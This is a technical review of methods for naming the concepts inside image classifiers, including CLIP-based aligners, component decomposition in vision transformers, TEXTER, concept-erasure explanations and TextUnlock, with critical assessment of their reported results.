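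The attribute scores were considerably less accurate. Their average AUROC (another name for AUC) was 0.8, where true labels would get 1, and it was at least 0.75 for 72% of the attributes. If the scores were only noisy versions of the attributes, one would expect them to lower class accuracy by more than 0.7 points, so there is probably some leakage as well.

The differences between attributes support the same conclusion. Object parts scored best, with nearly perfect AUROC, and colours scored worst. An aligner can get wheels right by recognising trucks and cars, but it can't get a truck's colour that way. The weak colour scores on real photographs also make it harder to draw strong conclusions from the eleven colour patches.

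The model misclassified one truck as a ship, and the concept that contributed most to the "ship" prediction was the colour blue, probably because of the sky. The "blue" score may well have been correct for the image, in which case the error came from the final layer, which had learned to associate blue with ships.

Concept scores can also describe a collection of images. ObjectNet, a set of photographs taken in people's homes that ImageNet models perform poorly on, had clearly higher "indoors" scores than ImageNet. For image search, Moayeri and colleagues set a separate threshold for each concept. To find images of a dog on a beach at sunset, for example, they required a score at least 2.25 standard deviations above average for "a dog" and at least 2 for the beach and sunset concepts. This worked better than searching with one long caption, partly because CLIP's text encoder often ignores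 negations.

They also turned vectors into words. They mapped the weight vector of each class in an ImageNet classifier into CLIP's space, then used the language model GPT-2, guided by CLIP, to produce one word for it. Paid raters judged whether the word fitted images of the class. For three backbones, between 92% and 95% of the words counted as relevant, including words for other objects common in the images, such as "freeway" for water towers. Between 60% and 71% of the words described the main object.

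### Do different models represent images similarly?

Moayeri and colleagues conclude from the success of these maps that models with different architectures and training represent inputs "relatively similarly". If so, an aligned score is faithful to the backbone in a fairly strong sense, because the aligner only re-expresses what the backbone already represents. If the maps fit well for some other reason, the score could depend heavily on regularities in ImageNet.

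Evidence beyond a good fit also supports the claim. Aligners needed only about a fifth of the training images. They also reached the target's accuracy after seeing images from only a third of the classes, so they can't simply be storing an answer for each class. Moayeri and colleagues ran these two tests with SimCLR, a self-supervised ResNet, as the target, so the results may not carry over to CLIP. They also fitted an aligner between the top 40 principal components of each model's features, the directions in which the features vary most. For many pairs of models, each component of one mostly predicted the component of about the same rank in the other. This held within groups of CLIP models and of ResNets, but not within supervised vision transformers.

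The main objection is that a regression fitted on ImageNet shows only what is predictable on ImageNet. Suppose a "backbone" outputs 1,000 numbers, with a 1 for the image's true class and 0 everywhere else. Least squares would map each class to the average CLIP embedding of its images, and R² would equal the share of CLIP's variation that is between classes. Retained accuracy could exceed 100%. If CLIP classified 70% of individual images correctly, but the average embedding was closest to the right name for 85% of classes, retained accuracy would be 121%. This backbone would also give zebras a high "striped" score, even though it represents nothing about stripes, trees or colours.

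Real backbones do better than this imaginary one, which would learn nothing about the classes missing from the fit. But a random third of ImageNet's classes is not a severe restriction, because it would include about 39 of the 118 dog breeds, and the other breeds look much the same.

Research on model stitching supports part of the objection. Stitching connects the first layers of one network to the last layers of another through a small trained map, and researchers have often taken high accuracy in the combined network as a sign of similar representations. *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* (Smith, Mannering and Marcu, 2025) stitched together models with very different biases, and even connected clustered random noise to networks trained on ImageNet. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* similarly argues that two models can look compatible while relying on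 different cues. For example, one backbone might recognise zebras by their outline and another by their stripes. An aligner could give both high "striped" scores for zebras, although the scores would be justified only for the second.

However, how one trains the connecting map matters. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, compared maps trained for classification accuracy with maps that minimise the distance between the two sets of features, as the aligner does. They tested whether each method finds that a layer is most similar to itself within one network, and to the corresponding layer in a separately trained copy.

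| How often the method picks the right layer | ResNet-18, same network | ResNet-18, other copy | Small transformer, same network | Small transformer, other copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for accuracy, judged by accuracy | 64% | 35% | 24% | 10% |
| Trained for distance, judged by accuracy | 100% | 66% | 100% | 12% |
| Trained for distance, judged by distance | 100% | 93% | 100% | 25% |

The comparison favours squared error over the classification loss, and suggests giving R², which measures distance, more weight than retained accuracy. For transformers, no version was reliable across copies.

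If two models represented images in the same way up to an affine map, aligning them in either direction would lose nothing. Because the results differ between the two directions, they better fit the weaker claim that, on ImageNet photographs, a good part of CLIP's embedding can be predicted linearly from the features of many other vision models.

### Convergence between vision and language models

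Researchers debate whether models trained on different kinds of data come to represent the world alike. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that they do. They found that as vision models and language models get larger, the distances between data points in their representations become more similar. The aligner doesn't rely on this convergence, because it maps one vision model to another and CLIP's training supplies the link to text. But convergence would make it less surprising that text vectors correspond to sensible directions in a backbone that was not trained on text.

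Two later studies add support. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) reports that vision-only and language-only models share semantic distinctions that match human judgements. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) studies the internal directions that most increase a model's tendency to output a given word or class. A single rotation, fitted on some of the words, mostly maps these directions from one model to another. Adding a rotated word vector to part of an image's representation changed which object a vision–language model reported there.

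Much of the other evidence rests on a measure called *mutual nearest neighbours*. For each image–caption pair, it takes the ten nearest images in the vision model's space and the ten nearest captions in the language model's space, and counts the pairs that appear in both lists. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) show that the result depends heavily on the size of the collection. The overlap fell from 13.5% with 1,024 pairs to 0.8% with 15 million, because the ten nearest neighbours in a larger collection are much closer to the query and the two models disagree about such fine differences. The overlap stayed stable when the number of neighbours grew with the collection. They conclude that the models share broad categories but organise the details within them differently. This would suggest that concept scores are more reliable for telling dogs from boats than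 for telling two patterns of fur apart.

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that measures that compare all distances at once give higher values to wider and deeper models, even when the models are unrelated. They corrected for this by shuffling the image–caption pairs to see what score chance alone produces. The correction lowered one such measure's correlation with the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They argue that models increasingly agree on which items are close to each other, but not on how far apart the items are.

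Whether the trend continues with newer language models depends partly on the captions. It weakened in tests by Koepke and colleagues, but *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation of 0.66 between capability and alignment on a dataset with detailed human-written captions. On clean captions, separately trained vision and language models had a nearest-neighbour overlap above 0.3, which is more than CLIP's own two encoders had. Pairs of models for the same kind of data, such as two vision models, reached about 0.5. This last figure is the most relevant to the aligner because it means that even two good vision models disagree about roughly half of an image's nearest neighbours.

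*Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues, 2026) is the most sceptical of these papers. It proves that a linear map can send every concept vector in one space to its counterpart in another only if every weighted sum that equals zero in the first space also equals zero in the second. For example, if "zebra" is exactly "horse" plus "stripes" in the backbone, the same must hold in the target. On analogies such as Paris to France and London to the UK, language models had the right answer among their top ten more than 75% of the time, and vision models less than 45%. This difference rules out a perfect linear map, but many of the analogies concern countries and cities, which photographs can hardly show. The gap might be smaller for concepts like "striped".

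They also compared the cosines that different models assign to the same pairs of images. Two sizes of the vision model DINOv3 typically differed by 0.07, while DINOv3 and CLIP's image encoder differed by about 0.55. Much of this larger gap may not hinder alignment, because CLIP gives even unrelated photographs a high cosine. If DINOv3 puts them near 0, this alone could account for a difference of nearly 0.5, and an aligner can remove such a shift through its offset b.

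Gideoni and colleagues' experiment on missing concepts is their most instructive for text-to-concept. They connected a frozen vision model to a frozen language model with a trained adapter, and left a few concepts that both models knew separately out of the paired training data. In a retrieval test, the combined model recognised these concepts in 3.8% of cases, compared with 81.0% when the data included them. With a much larger language model, the figures were 21.5% and 87.3%. Text-to-concept's aligner may extend better to missing concepts, because it connects two vision models and worked with a third of the classes in the SimCLR test. One could check this by fitting an aligner on ImageNet without zebras, tigers and other striped things, and comparing its "striped" scores with CLIP's on the images left out.

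## Aligning only the features a classifier used

A text-to-concept score does not depend on the predicted class. Suppose a backbone has only two features, one for whiskers and one for cushions, and a photograph of a cat on a sofa gives them the values 1 and 3. If the classifier's weights for "cat" are 2 and 0, the whiskers add 2 to the class score and the cushions add nothing. The cushion value is still three times the whisker value, so "cushions" describes the image well even though it does not explain the prediction.

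*Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* reports that text-to-concept produced "cushions" for an image classified as a cat, and "sedan shape", "dashboard" and "steering wheel" for one classified as a person. Text-to-concept also produces the same phrases for every candidate class, so it can't explain why the model chose one over another.

Three methods try to close this gap by changing what the aligner translates. One isolates parts of the network, another isolates features that support one class, and the third isolates concepts whose removal changes the output.

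### Splitting a transformer's representation

Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024), in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, use the structure of vision transformers (ViTs). A ViT cuts the image into patches, called tokens, and passes them through a series of blocks. Each block contains several attention heads, which move information between tokens, and an MLP, a small network that processes each token separately. Every head and MLP adds its output to a running total. The final representation z is therefore a sum,

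$$z = c_{\text{init}} + \sum_{i} c_i,$$

where $c_i$ is the contribution of component i and $c_{\text{init}}$ collects everything from the earlier layers.

Researchers had already split CLIP's own image embedding in this way. Other transformers are harder to split because some, such as Swin and MaxViT, also merge or pool tokens. The RepDecompose algorithm splits them automatically by working backwards from z through the recorded computation. Applying a linear operation to a sum is the same as applying it to each part and adding the results, so the algorithm can carry the split through every linear step, stopping at non-linear ones. For DeiT, a transformer trained on ImageNet, it yields 65 heads and MLPs from the last few blocks.

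The split counts only direct contributions. If an early head detects water and a later head uses that to recognise a beach, the split attributes the beach to the later head. Balasubramanian and colleagues list this as a limitation.

### One linear map per component

CLIP is not involved until the contributions need names. A method called COMPALIGN fits a separate linear map $f_i$ for each component by minimising

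$$\mathbb{E}\left[1 - \cos\Big(\sum_i f_i(c_i),\; z_{\text{CLIP}}\Big)\right] + \lambda \sum_i \lVert f_i^\top f_i - I \rVert_F.$$

The first term is the average cosine distance between the sum of the mapped contributions and CLIP's embedding of the same image. Training needs no labels or text.

The second term keeps the maps from distorting what each component does. Suppose a head's output varies by 3 units with shape and by 1 unit with texture. A map that multiplies the shape direction by 0.2 and the texture direction by 2 changes these to 0.6 and 2, so comparing the mapped output with CLIP's text vectors would make a shape head look like a texture head. Balasubramanian and colleagues therefore want a vector that is longer than another before mapping to remain longer afterward, both within a component and between components.

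They prove that only rotations and reflections, all multiplied by the same constant, satisfy this. Two vectors of equal length must still have equal lengths after mapping, because neither is longer than the other. Each map therefore multiplies every length by a constant, and comparing lengths across components shows that this constant is the same for all the maps. A linear map that scales all lengths equally also preserves angles, so $f_i^\top f_i = kI$. The penalty pushes the maps towards this with $k = 1$.

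In practice the condition holds only approximately, because the penalty has a small weight (λ = 1/768) and a map from 768 dimensions to CLIP's 512 has to send some directions to zero.

Separate maps also create a problem that the penalty doesn't address. If all components shared one map f, the mapped contributions would add up to f(z), and the method would amount to text-to-concept. With separate maps, the sum could match CLIP partly by using information that never reaches the classifier's last layer. For example, two heads might contribute opposite vectors that cancel in z, but two different rotations could turn them into vectors that don't cancel.

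### The comparison on DeiT

To compare mapping methods, Balasubramanian and colleagues needed descriptions of each component that don't depend on CLIP. DeiT-B/16's last layer has a weight vector for each ImageNet class, in the same space as the components' contributions. They used an existing algorithm, TextSpan, to find the class vectors along which each component's output varies most, and took the top ten classes as the reference. They then mapped the contributions into CLIP's space, ran TextSpan with CLIP's text embeddings of the class names, and counted how many of the resulting classes exactly matched the reference.

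| Mapping method | Share of the ten classes that match | Cosine distance to CLIP's embedding |
|---|---|---|
| One map for all components | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| Separate maps, no penalty | 0.155 | 0.18 |
| Separate maps with penalty (COMPALIGN) | 0.185 | 0.17 |

Picking ten classes at random from 1,000 would give a match rate of about 0.01, so all three methods recover something about the components. But even COMPALIGN gets fewer than two out of ten right. For one component, the reference lists furniture and rooms, such as "wardrobe", "library" and "bathtub". COMPALIGN's list includes "bathtub", "dining table" and "shoji screen", but also "snorkel" and "red wolf". Exact matching is strict, since it gives no credit for "filing cabinet" when the reference has "medicine cabinet". Still, any single phrase among a component's top phrases is not very reliable.

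The penalty also slightly improved the fit to CLIP. A penalty can't lower the smallest possible error on the training images, so the improvement probably comes from less overfitting or easier optimisation.

### Removing components from the model

A name from CLIP is more convincing if removing the named component has the expected effect. Balasubramanian and colleagues remove a component by replacing its contribution with the average contribution over the dataset.

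The first ablations removed whole layers, starting from the end of the network. CLIP and DINOv2, which were not trained on ImageNet, lost all their ImageNet accuracy after a few layers were removed. DeiT, DINO, Swin and MaxViT, which were trained on ImageNet, reached zero accuracy only after more than half their layers were removed. This suggests that ImageNet-trained models store useful features redundantly, which makes it harder to assign one role to one component.

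They therefore score every pair of component and feature instead of labelling components. For "pattern", they take text vectors such as "striped pattern" and "spotted pattern", and project both the component's mapped contribution and the mapped total onto the space these vectors span. The score is the correlation between the two projections over many images. To check the resulting rankings of components, they also ranked components by how closely each one's similarity to a text tracks CLIP's own similarity to that text. The rank correlation between the two orderings was between 0.68 and 0.85, but both orderings depend on CLIP.

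The Waterbirds test is more informative because it measures the classifier's accuracy. The dataset shows cut-out birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and classifiers tend to rely on the background. Balasubramanian and colleagues removed the ten components that scored high for "location" but not for "bird". The table shows accuracy before and after the removal for three of the six models.

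| Images | DeiT | DINO | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 98.5% → 97.1% | 98.5% → 94.4% | 92.0% → 81.4% |
| Waterbird on land | 73.3% → 81.5% | 80.0% → 91.1% | 50.7% → 74.6% |
| Landbird on water | 78.7% → 88.6% | 83.2% → 94.3% | 53.4% → 74.4% |
| Landbird on land | 99.1% → 98.0% | 98.2% → 95.6% | 94.8% → 85.7% |

Accuracy fell where the background had helped and rose where it had misled, as one would expect if the removed components carried the background. Removing ten arbitrary components would probably not raise accuracy on exactly the two conflicting groups. Worst-group accuracy rose for all six models, though by only about one point for DINOv2, which was already at 96.7%.

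In this test, CLIP only helps choose the components, and the backbone's own behaviour shows whether the choice was good. Because the evidence is about a group of ten components, it does not confirm the phrases attached to any one of them. It also does not explain individual predictions, since the scores describe what a component does across a dataset.

### TEXTER: describing an image made from the decisive features

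*Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* proposes TEXTER, which explains one prediction at a time. It works in five steps:

1. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the feature vector as a longer list of units, eight times as long, in which only the largest 10% are non-zero.
2. TEXTER computes how much each unit contributes to the score of the predicted class and keeps the top six.
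3. It synthesises a *concept image* by adjusting an input image until the six units respond as strongly as possible. To keep the result looking fairly natural, it fixes how much of each spatial frequency the image contains and changes only how these frequencies line up.
4. The concept image goes through the backbone and then through an affine aligner, trained in the same way as text-to-concept's.
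5. TEXTER compares the aligned vector with about 130 candidate phrases and returns the three most similar.

The contribution in the second step comes from integrated gradients, which multiplies a unit's value by the average slope of the class score as all units grow from zero to their actual values. If the classifier ends in a linear layer, as image classifiers usually do, the slope is constant and the formula reduces to

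$$s_j = z_j\,(w_c \cdot d_j),$$

where $z_j$ is the value of unit j, $d_j$ is the direction in feature space that the unit stands for, and $w_c$ is the weight vector of class c. In the cat example, the whisker feature scores 1 × 2 = 2 and the cushion feature scores 3 × 0 = 0, so TEXTER would drop the cushions.

The first three steps use the backbone and an autoencoder trained on its features, but not CLIP. The last two use CLIP, and the candidate phrases come from two other models. GPT-3.5 lists 100 phrases for the class without access to the image, and Qwen2.5-VL, which takes images and text, adds 30 using the image. Both models receive the predicted class. The explanation can therefore contain only things that a language model already associates with that class, so a classifier that relies on something unexpected may get a conventional explanation.

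The aligner also has to work on unfamiliar inputs. It learned from photographs, and the concept images are synthetic.

### How faithful TEXTER's explanations are

One test measured how often the classifier gave the concept image the same class as the original, using 1,000 ImageNet images. The table shows the results.

| Classifier | Without the autoencoder | With the autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 92% | 80% |
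| ResNet-50 | 92% | 83% |
| DINO ResNet-50 | 79% | 48% |
| ViT | 11% | 99% |
| DINO ViT-S/8 | 8% | 89% |

The autoencoder is essential for transformers, which fits the idea that their individual features mix several concepts, but it does some harm for the convolutional networks. A high percentage is a weak test of faithfulness because TEXTER picks units that raise the class score and then maximises them, so the classifier ought to recognise the class. The test also does not measure how much of the original class score the six units account for. That share could be small, since about 1,600 units are active for each image in a ResNet-50.

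Another test measures how well the phrases match the concept images. TEXTER beat text-to-concept on every measure and classifier, but it had chosen its phrases to match those images, while text-to-concept had matched its phrases to the original photographs. When the phrases were compared with the original photographs instead, text-to-concept did better throughout.

The most relevant test measures how the class score changes as the image is altered. CLIPSeg, a model built on CLIP, marks the region that each phrase describes. The test then adds these regions step by step to a blank image, or deletes them from the original. A good explanation should give a high area under the score curve for insertion and a low one for deletion. The table shows averages over the five classifiers, on photographs that often contain several objects.

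| Source of the phrases | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice from the candidates | 0.455 | 0.305 |
| Text-to-concept | 0.458 | 0.308 |
| TEXTER | 0.485 | 0.275 |

TEXTER came first on all five classifiers, and text-to-concept did no better than chance. Part of TEXTER's lead may come from being given the class to explain. When a classifier predicts both "person" and "TV monitor" for a photograph, the candidates include phrases for both classes. Choosing any phrase about people is enough to mark the right region for "person". A random choice among the phrases for the class being explained would be a fairer baseline.

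The TEXTER paper also acknowledges that image regions are too coarse to separate some concepts. "Cat body" and "striped pattern" mark nearly the same pixels, so the test can't show which one mattered.

Some conclusions about particular models seem premature. For bee eaters, the explanations for the two transformers included "pair bonding behavior" and "mating display", which the paper attributes to transformers' use of relationships and context. But the method that generates concept images tends to repeat patterns, and an image with two copies of a bird could produce the same phrases. TEXTER averages over six small crops to reduce this effect.

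### Removing concepts and running the classifier again

TEXTER finds features that support a class but does not test whether the named concept matters. Canizales and colleagues test this by erasing concepts and checking the prediction. They fit two affine maps with squared error on the same images, one from the backbone's features to CLIP's space and one back. For each image, they map the feature vector into CLIP's space, erase some concepts, map the result back, and run the classifier's last layer on it.

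They look for two kinds of explanation. A *contrastive* explanation is a minimal set of concepts whose erasure changes the predicted class. An *abductive* explanation is a minimal set that is enough to keep the predicted class when the method erases every other concept in the vocabulary. A set is minimal if no smaller part of it has the same effect.

Erasing one concept tends to disturb others, because their vectors overlap. Canizales and colleagues' own erasure method looks for the smallest change to the embedding z that sets the erased concepts' scores to zero and leaves the others alone:

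$$r = z - C\,G^{+}\,(C^\top z - t), \qquad G = C^\top C.$$

The columns of C are the concept vectors, t lists the desired scores, and $G^+$ is the pseudoinverse of G. For example, let "sea" be (1, 0), "harbour" be (0.6, 0.8) and z be (0.5, 0.5), so that the scores are 0.5 and 0.7. Setting the first coordinate of z to 0 would remove the sea score but also lower the harbour score to 0.4. The formula gives (0, 0.875), which has a sea score of 0 and keeps the harbour score at 0.7.

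They also tried two existing methods. SPLiCE rewrites the embedding as a sum of a few concept vectors and drops the unwanted ones. LEACE changes the embedding as little as possible while ensuring that no linear classifier can detect the concept.

A vocabulary of 300 concepts has too many subsets to check. To make the search manageable, Canizales and colleagues assume that restoring an erased concept never moves the prediction away from the original class. They tested this by adding up to ten random concepts to abductive explanations. The prediction stayed the same in 53% to 99% of the checks, depending on the case, so some supposedly sufficient sets are sufficient only most of the time. They prove that contrastive explanations don't need the assumption.

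### What the two maps lose

The last layer receives only the information that remains after features are mapped to CLIP's space and back. Canizales and colleagues checked this by using concept activation vectors, trained directly on the backbone's features, as concept detectors. The table shows the average output of the "horns" detector on a set of images.

| Classifier | Original features | After mapping to CLIP and back | After also erasing "horns" |
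|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, zero-shot | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| VGG19 | 0.99 | 0.44 | 0.28 |

Erasure lowers the detector's output in every row, as it should, but never to zero. For VGG19, the round trip alone does much more damage than the erasure. Canizales and colleagues suggest this is because VGG19 has 4,096 features while CLIP's space has 512 dimensions.

The choice of return map also matters. When the return map was the mathematical inverse of the first map, erasing "wheels" raised the wheel detector's output from 0.93 to 10.6. When the return map was fitted to data instead, the same erasure lowered the output from 0.92 to 0.79, which is the right direction but a modest drop for a concept that had supposedly been removed.

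### The behaviours and their explanations

Canizales and colleagues studied groups of images on which a model behaves the same way, such as cars that it classifies correctly or lakes that it mistakes for pasture. They tested three classifiers (zero-shot CLIP, ResNet-18 and VGG19) on everyday photographs (RIVAL10) and satellite images (EuroSAT). They left out images whose prediction stayed the same after they erased every concept in the vocabulary. The table gives some of the most common explanations. A minus sign means the concept's score is below average, and the last column is the share of the group's images that the explanation applies to.

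| Classifier and images | Explanation | Kind | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, cars | wheel, barrier (−) | Contrastive | 89% |
| ResNet-18, cars | flight (−) | Abductive | 88% |
| ResNet-18, misclassified trucks | taxi | Contrastive | 70% |
| VGG19, cats | milk | Abductive | 57% |
| VGG19, lakes mistaken for pasture | sea | Contrastive | 100% |
| VGG19, annual crops from above | modest | Abductive | 96% |

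Several of these make sense. Wheels are good evidence for a car, and a low "flight" score separates cars from planes, another class in the dataset. For the misclassified trucks, erasing "taxi" changed the wrong prediction in 70% of cases, although not necessarily to "truck".

A few explanations usually covered a whole group. In each of the four groups that Canizales and colleagues examine in most detail, at least one erasure method needed five or fewer explanations to cover every image. Explanations with one or two concepts applied to more images than longer ones.

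Some of the concept names are hard to believe, such as "modesty" as something VGG19 uses to recognise farmland. When Canizales and colleagues used a language model to judge whether concepts were relevant, VGG19 had the fewest plausible explanations. They suggest that this may reflect the poor quality of its linear maps more than how it classifies images. For the lakes, erasing "smoke", "dust", "comet" or "ocean" also changed the prediction on every image. Those predictions may have been so fragile that almost any edit would change them. Erasing random directions by the same amount would show whether the named directions have a larger effect.

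One explanation for ships is "bay" with a low score for "velvet". Canizales and colleagues also interpret this as a sign that the model separates the two meanings of "bay", the coastal feature and the horse colour. But the classifier here is CLIP itself, whose text encoder gives both meanings a single vector. A vision model trained without text has no word to disambiguate, so a similar explanation for ResNet-18 would reflect CLIP's text vector more than the backbone.

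This method tests the backbone's decision most directly, because the backbone's own last layer produces the new prediction. If erasing a direction changes the prediction, the last layer uses that direction. Whether the direction is correctly named still depends on CLIP and both maps.

### Removing the concept from the picture

Canizales and colleagues tested the names by using an image generator to remove the concepts in contrastive explanations from the photographs, such as "sea" and "freight" for ships or "driver" and "parking" for cars. Erasing the same concepts from the embedding had changed the prediction, but after the photographs were edited, the models still predicted the original class for 96% of the images.

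The edited images still had positive scores for the missing concepts. Canizales and colleagues conclude that vision encoders may infer concepts from context, so that a ship on a white background still suggests the sea.

A less favorable explanation is that the "sea" score partly reflects the presence of a ship, since ships in photographs are usually on water. Erasing "sea" from the embedding would then remove some of the evidence for the ship itself, which would explain why this changes the prediction and editing the photograph does not. Comparing "sea" scores for ships in dry dock with those for empty ocean would help distinguish the two explanations.

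## Doing without CLIP: matching text to the classifier's own outputs

All the methods so far link images to concept names through CLIP or another model trained on images and text together. Sammani and colleagues instead connect text to an image classifier using only the classifier's own predictions and a text encoder trained without images. They call the mapping method TextUnlock and the concept bottleneck model they build with it U-F²-CBM.

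### The case against a CLIP teacher

Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis start their argument with someone who already has a good specialist classifier. In an earlier version of the work, *Unlocking Text Capabilities in Vision Models* (2025), they say that such a model typically outperforms zero-shot vision–language models. Retraining it on images and captions, as CLIP was trained, would be impractical and would change how it makes decisions.

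Label-free bottlenecks and text-to-concept avoid retraining, but Sammani and colleagues object that both interpret the classifier through CLIP's notion of similarity. They see this as not fundamentally different from replacing the classifier with a CLIP-based bottleneck. It can also introduce CLIP's faults, such as its tendency to be misled by words written in the picture. They add that text-to-concept discards the classifier's class probabilities.

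The last point is correct, since the aligner never uses the classifier's last layer. But the claim that these methods amount to interpreting CLIP seems too strong. An aligned score is a linear prediction of CLIP's score from the backbone's features, so the backbone limits what the score can capture. For example, CLIP's sensitivity to written words can carry over only if the backbone's features also reflect the writing. CLIP still determines which pattern in the features gets the name "striped".

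### Training against the classifier's own probabilities

TextUnlock works as follows:

1. The frozen classifier processes an image. This gives the feature vector f and, after the last layer and a softmax, a probability $o_i$ for each of the K classes.
2. A frozen text encoder turns the prompt "an image of a {class}" into a vector $u_i$ for each class. Sammani and colleagues use MiniLM, a sentence encoder whose vectors have 384 entries.
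3. A trainable network maps f to a vector $\tilde f$, also with 384 entries. The cosine between $\tilde f$ and $u_i$ is the new score $s_i$ for class i.
4. Training adjusts this network so that the new scores favour the same classes as the original probabilities.

The loss for one image is the cross-entropy between the two sets of probabilities:

$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} o_i \log p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j}}.$$

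Training needs images but no labels, because the classifier's own outputs are the targets. Using the true labels instead would pull the new model away from the classifier's actual behaviour, which includes its mistakes.

The class names are the only link between the two spaces. The classifier's "zebra" output and the encoder's vector for "an image of a zebra" refer to the same thing, and ImageNet provides 1,000 such pairs. Sammani and colleagues expect the mapping to extend to related words, such as "freshwater", "fins" and "orange" for "goldfish", because the text encoder already places them near the class name. They deliberately leave out class descriptions, since these would steer the mapping toward particular features.

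They describe the training as preserving the classifier's probability distribution, but the formula can't do this exactly, because cosines lie between −1 and 1. Even if the correct class scored 1 and the other 999 scored −1, the softmax would give the correct class a probability of only 0.7%. CLIP avoids this problem by multiplying its cosines by 100 before the softmax, but neither the formula nor the published pseudocode includes such a factor. The loss can therefore preserve the classifier's ranking of the classes, but not its confidence.

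### What the loss teaches about concepts

The loss depends on the image only through the probabilities $o_i$. Setting its gradient to zero, with $\tilde f$ held at length 1, shows that the best possible vector for an image satisfies

$$\tilde f \;\propto\; \sum_{i=1}^{K} (o_i - p_i)\, u_i .$$

Because the $p_i$ are all small and fairly similar, this is roughly the average of the class-name vectors weighted by the classifier's probabilities, minus their unweighted average. A concept's score is then a weighted average of its text-encoder similarities to the class names.

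Suppose the text encoder gives "striped" a similarity of 0.45 with the zebra prompt, 0.10 with the koala prompt and 0.08 with the average class prompt. If the classifier gives an image a probability of 0.9 for zebra and 0.1 for koala, the "striped" score before rescaling is 0.9 × 0.45 + 0.1 × 0.10 − 0.08, or about 0.34. An image of a zebra in deep shadow with no visible stripes would get the same score if the classifier gave it the same probabilities.

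In practice the network won't reach the optimum, so images with equal probabilities will get somewhat different scores, but the training doesn't push these differences to reflect stripes. The smaller probabilities can be more informative. If the classifier gives some probability to "tiger" when the stripes are prominent, the "striped" score will rise because of the stripes. A very confident classifier provides little of this information.

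The concept scores should therefore be faithful to the backbone in one respect, because they follow the classifier's decisions. They are faithful to the concept only if the text encoder's associations with the predicted classes hold for the image.

### The mapping network

Moayeri and colleagues restricted their aligner to an affine map so that it couldn't learn concepts of its own. TextUnlock uses a more flexible network with two hidden layers, each twice as wide as the feature vector, and an output layer. For a ResNet-50, this network has about 27 million weights, slightly more than the ResNet-50 itself, although Sammani and colleagues call the network lightweight.

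They tried smaller versions with a ResNet-50, whose original accuracy on ImageNet is 76.13%:

| | Layers as wide as the feature vector | Layers twice as wide |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | 72.5% | 74.0% |
| Two hidden layers | 75.4% | 75.8% |

The largest version performed best, and there is no result for a purely linear map. A linear map would probably do worse, partly because it has to compress the 2,048 features into 384 numbers. The network's flexibility is less of a risk here than it would be in an aligner, because the network is never trained to predict concept scores. But it makes it harder to tell which of the backbone's features a concept score depends on.

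Other choices mattered much less. Three other sentence encoders gave accuracies between 75.73% and 75.78%. With a ViT-B/16, the worst of 19 prompt wordings lowered accuracy by 0.36 points. These tests measure only whether the model recognises the classes, so they don't show whether the encoders agree about concepts.

### A bottleneck without newly trained weights

After training, the text encoder can encode any concept, and an image's score for that concept is the cosine between the concept's vector and $\tilde f$. Sammani and colleagues use the 20,000 most common English words as the concepts. For each class, they remove the class name, the words in it, and the synonyms, broader categories and related species that a language model finds.

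Other bottleneck models train a final layer to turn concept scores into class scores. Sammani and colleagues instead set each weight to the text encoder's similarity between the concept and the class prompt. If the rows of C are the concept vectors and the rows of U are the class-prompt vectors, the class scores are

$$S = (\tilde f\, C^\top)(C\, U^\top) = \tilde f\,(C^\top C)\,U^\top .$$

Each concept contributes its score in the image times its similarity to the class. For example, if "striped" scores 0.4 in an image and has a similarity of 0.5 to the zebra prompt, it adds 0.2 to the zebra score. Changing the concept list only requires encoding the new words.

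Untrained weights work much better here than in EZPC, which has the same structure. One likely reason is that a sentence encoder's vectors for unrelated words overlap less than CLIP's. Another is that TextUnlock trains $\tilde f$ directly against text vectors, so there is no modality gap between them.

The second form of the equation shows how little the bottleneck restricts the model. If $C^\top C$ were the identity matrix, the concepts would have no effect on the class scores. If 20,000 random vectors replaced the words, $C^\top C$ would be close to a multiple of the identity, because there are so many more vectors than dimensions. It would stretch every direction by between about 0.74 and 1.30 times the average. The model would probably keep almost all of its accuracy even though the "concepts" meant nothing.

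### How much accuracy survives

The table shows ImageNet accuracy for five of the roughly 40 classifiers that Sammani and colleagues converted.

| Classifier | Original | After TextUnlock | As a concept bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.13% | 75.80% | 73.9% |
| DenseNet161 | 77.14% | 77.04% | 75.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 81.07% | 80.70% | 79.3% |
| DINOv2-B | 84.22% | 84.40% | 82.6% |
| ConvNeXtV2-B, larger images | 87.50% | 87.34% | 86.4% |

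TextUnlock lowers accuracy by about 0.2 points on average, and the bottleneck lowers it by a further one to two points in these cases. But similar accuracy does not prove that the predictions are the same. Two models with accuracies of 76.13% and 75.80% could disagree on up to 48% of images if they never made mistakes on the same ones. The real disagreement is surely much smaller, because the training copies the original model's outputs, including its mistakes. Reporting how often the two models predict the same class would have tested the claim directly.

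Sammani and colleagues also compare their bottleneck with six CLIP-based methods, all using the same concept list. Their ResNet-50 model reached 73.9% accuracy. Among the models with a CLIP ResNet-50 backbone, DN-CBM did best at 72.9%, and the label-free method reached 67.5%. With a ViT-B/16, their model scored 79.3%, slightly behind DN-CBM at 79.5% and ahead of the label-free method at 75.4%. Their much larger leads come from newer classifiers that were more accurate to begin with.

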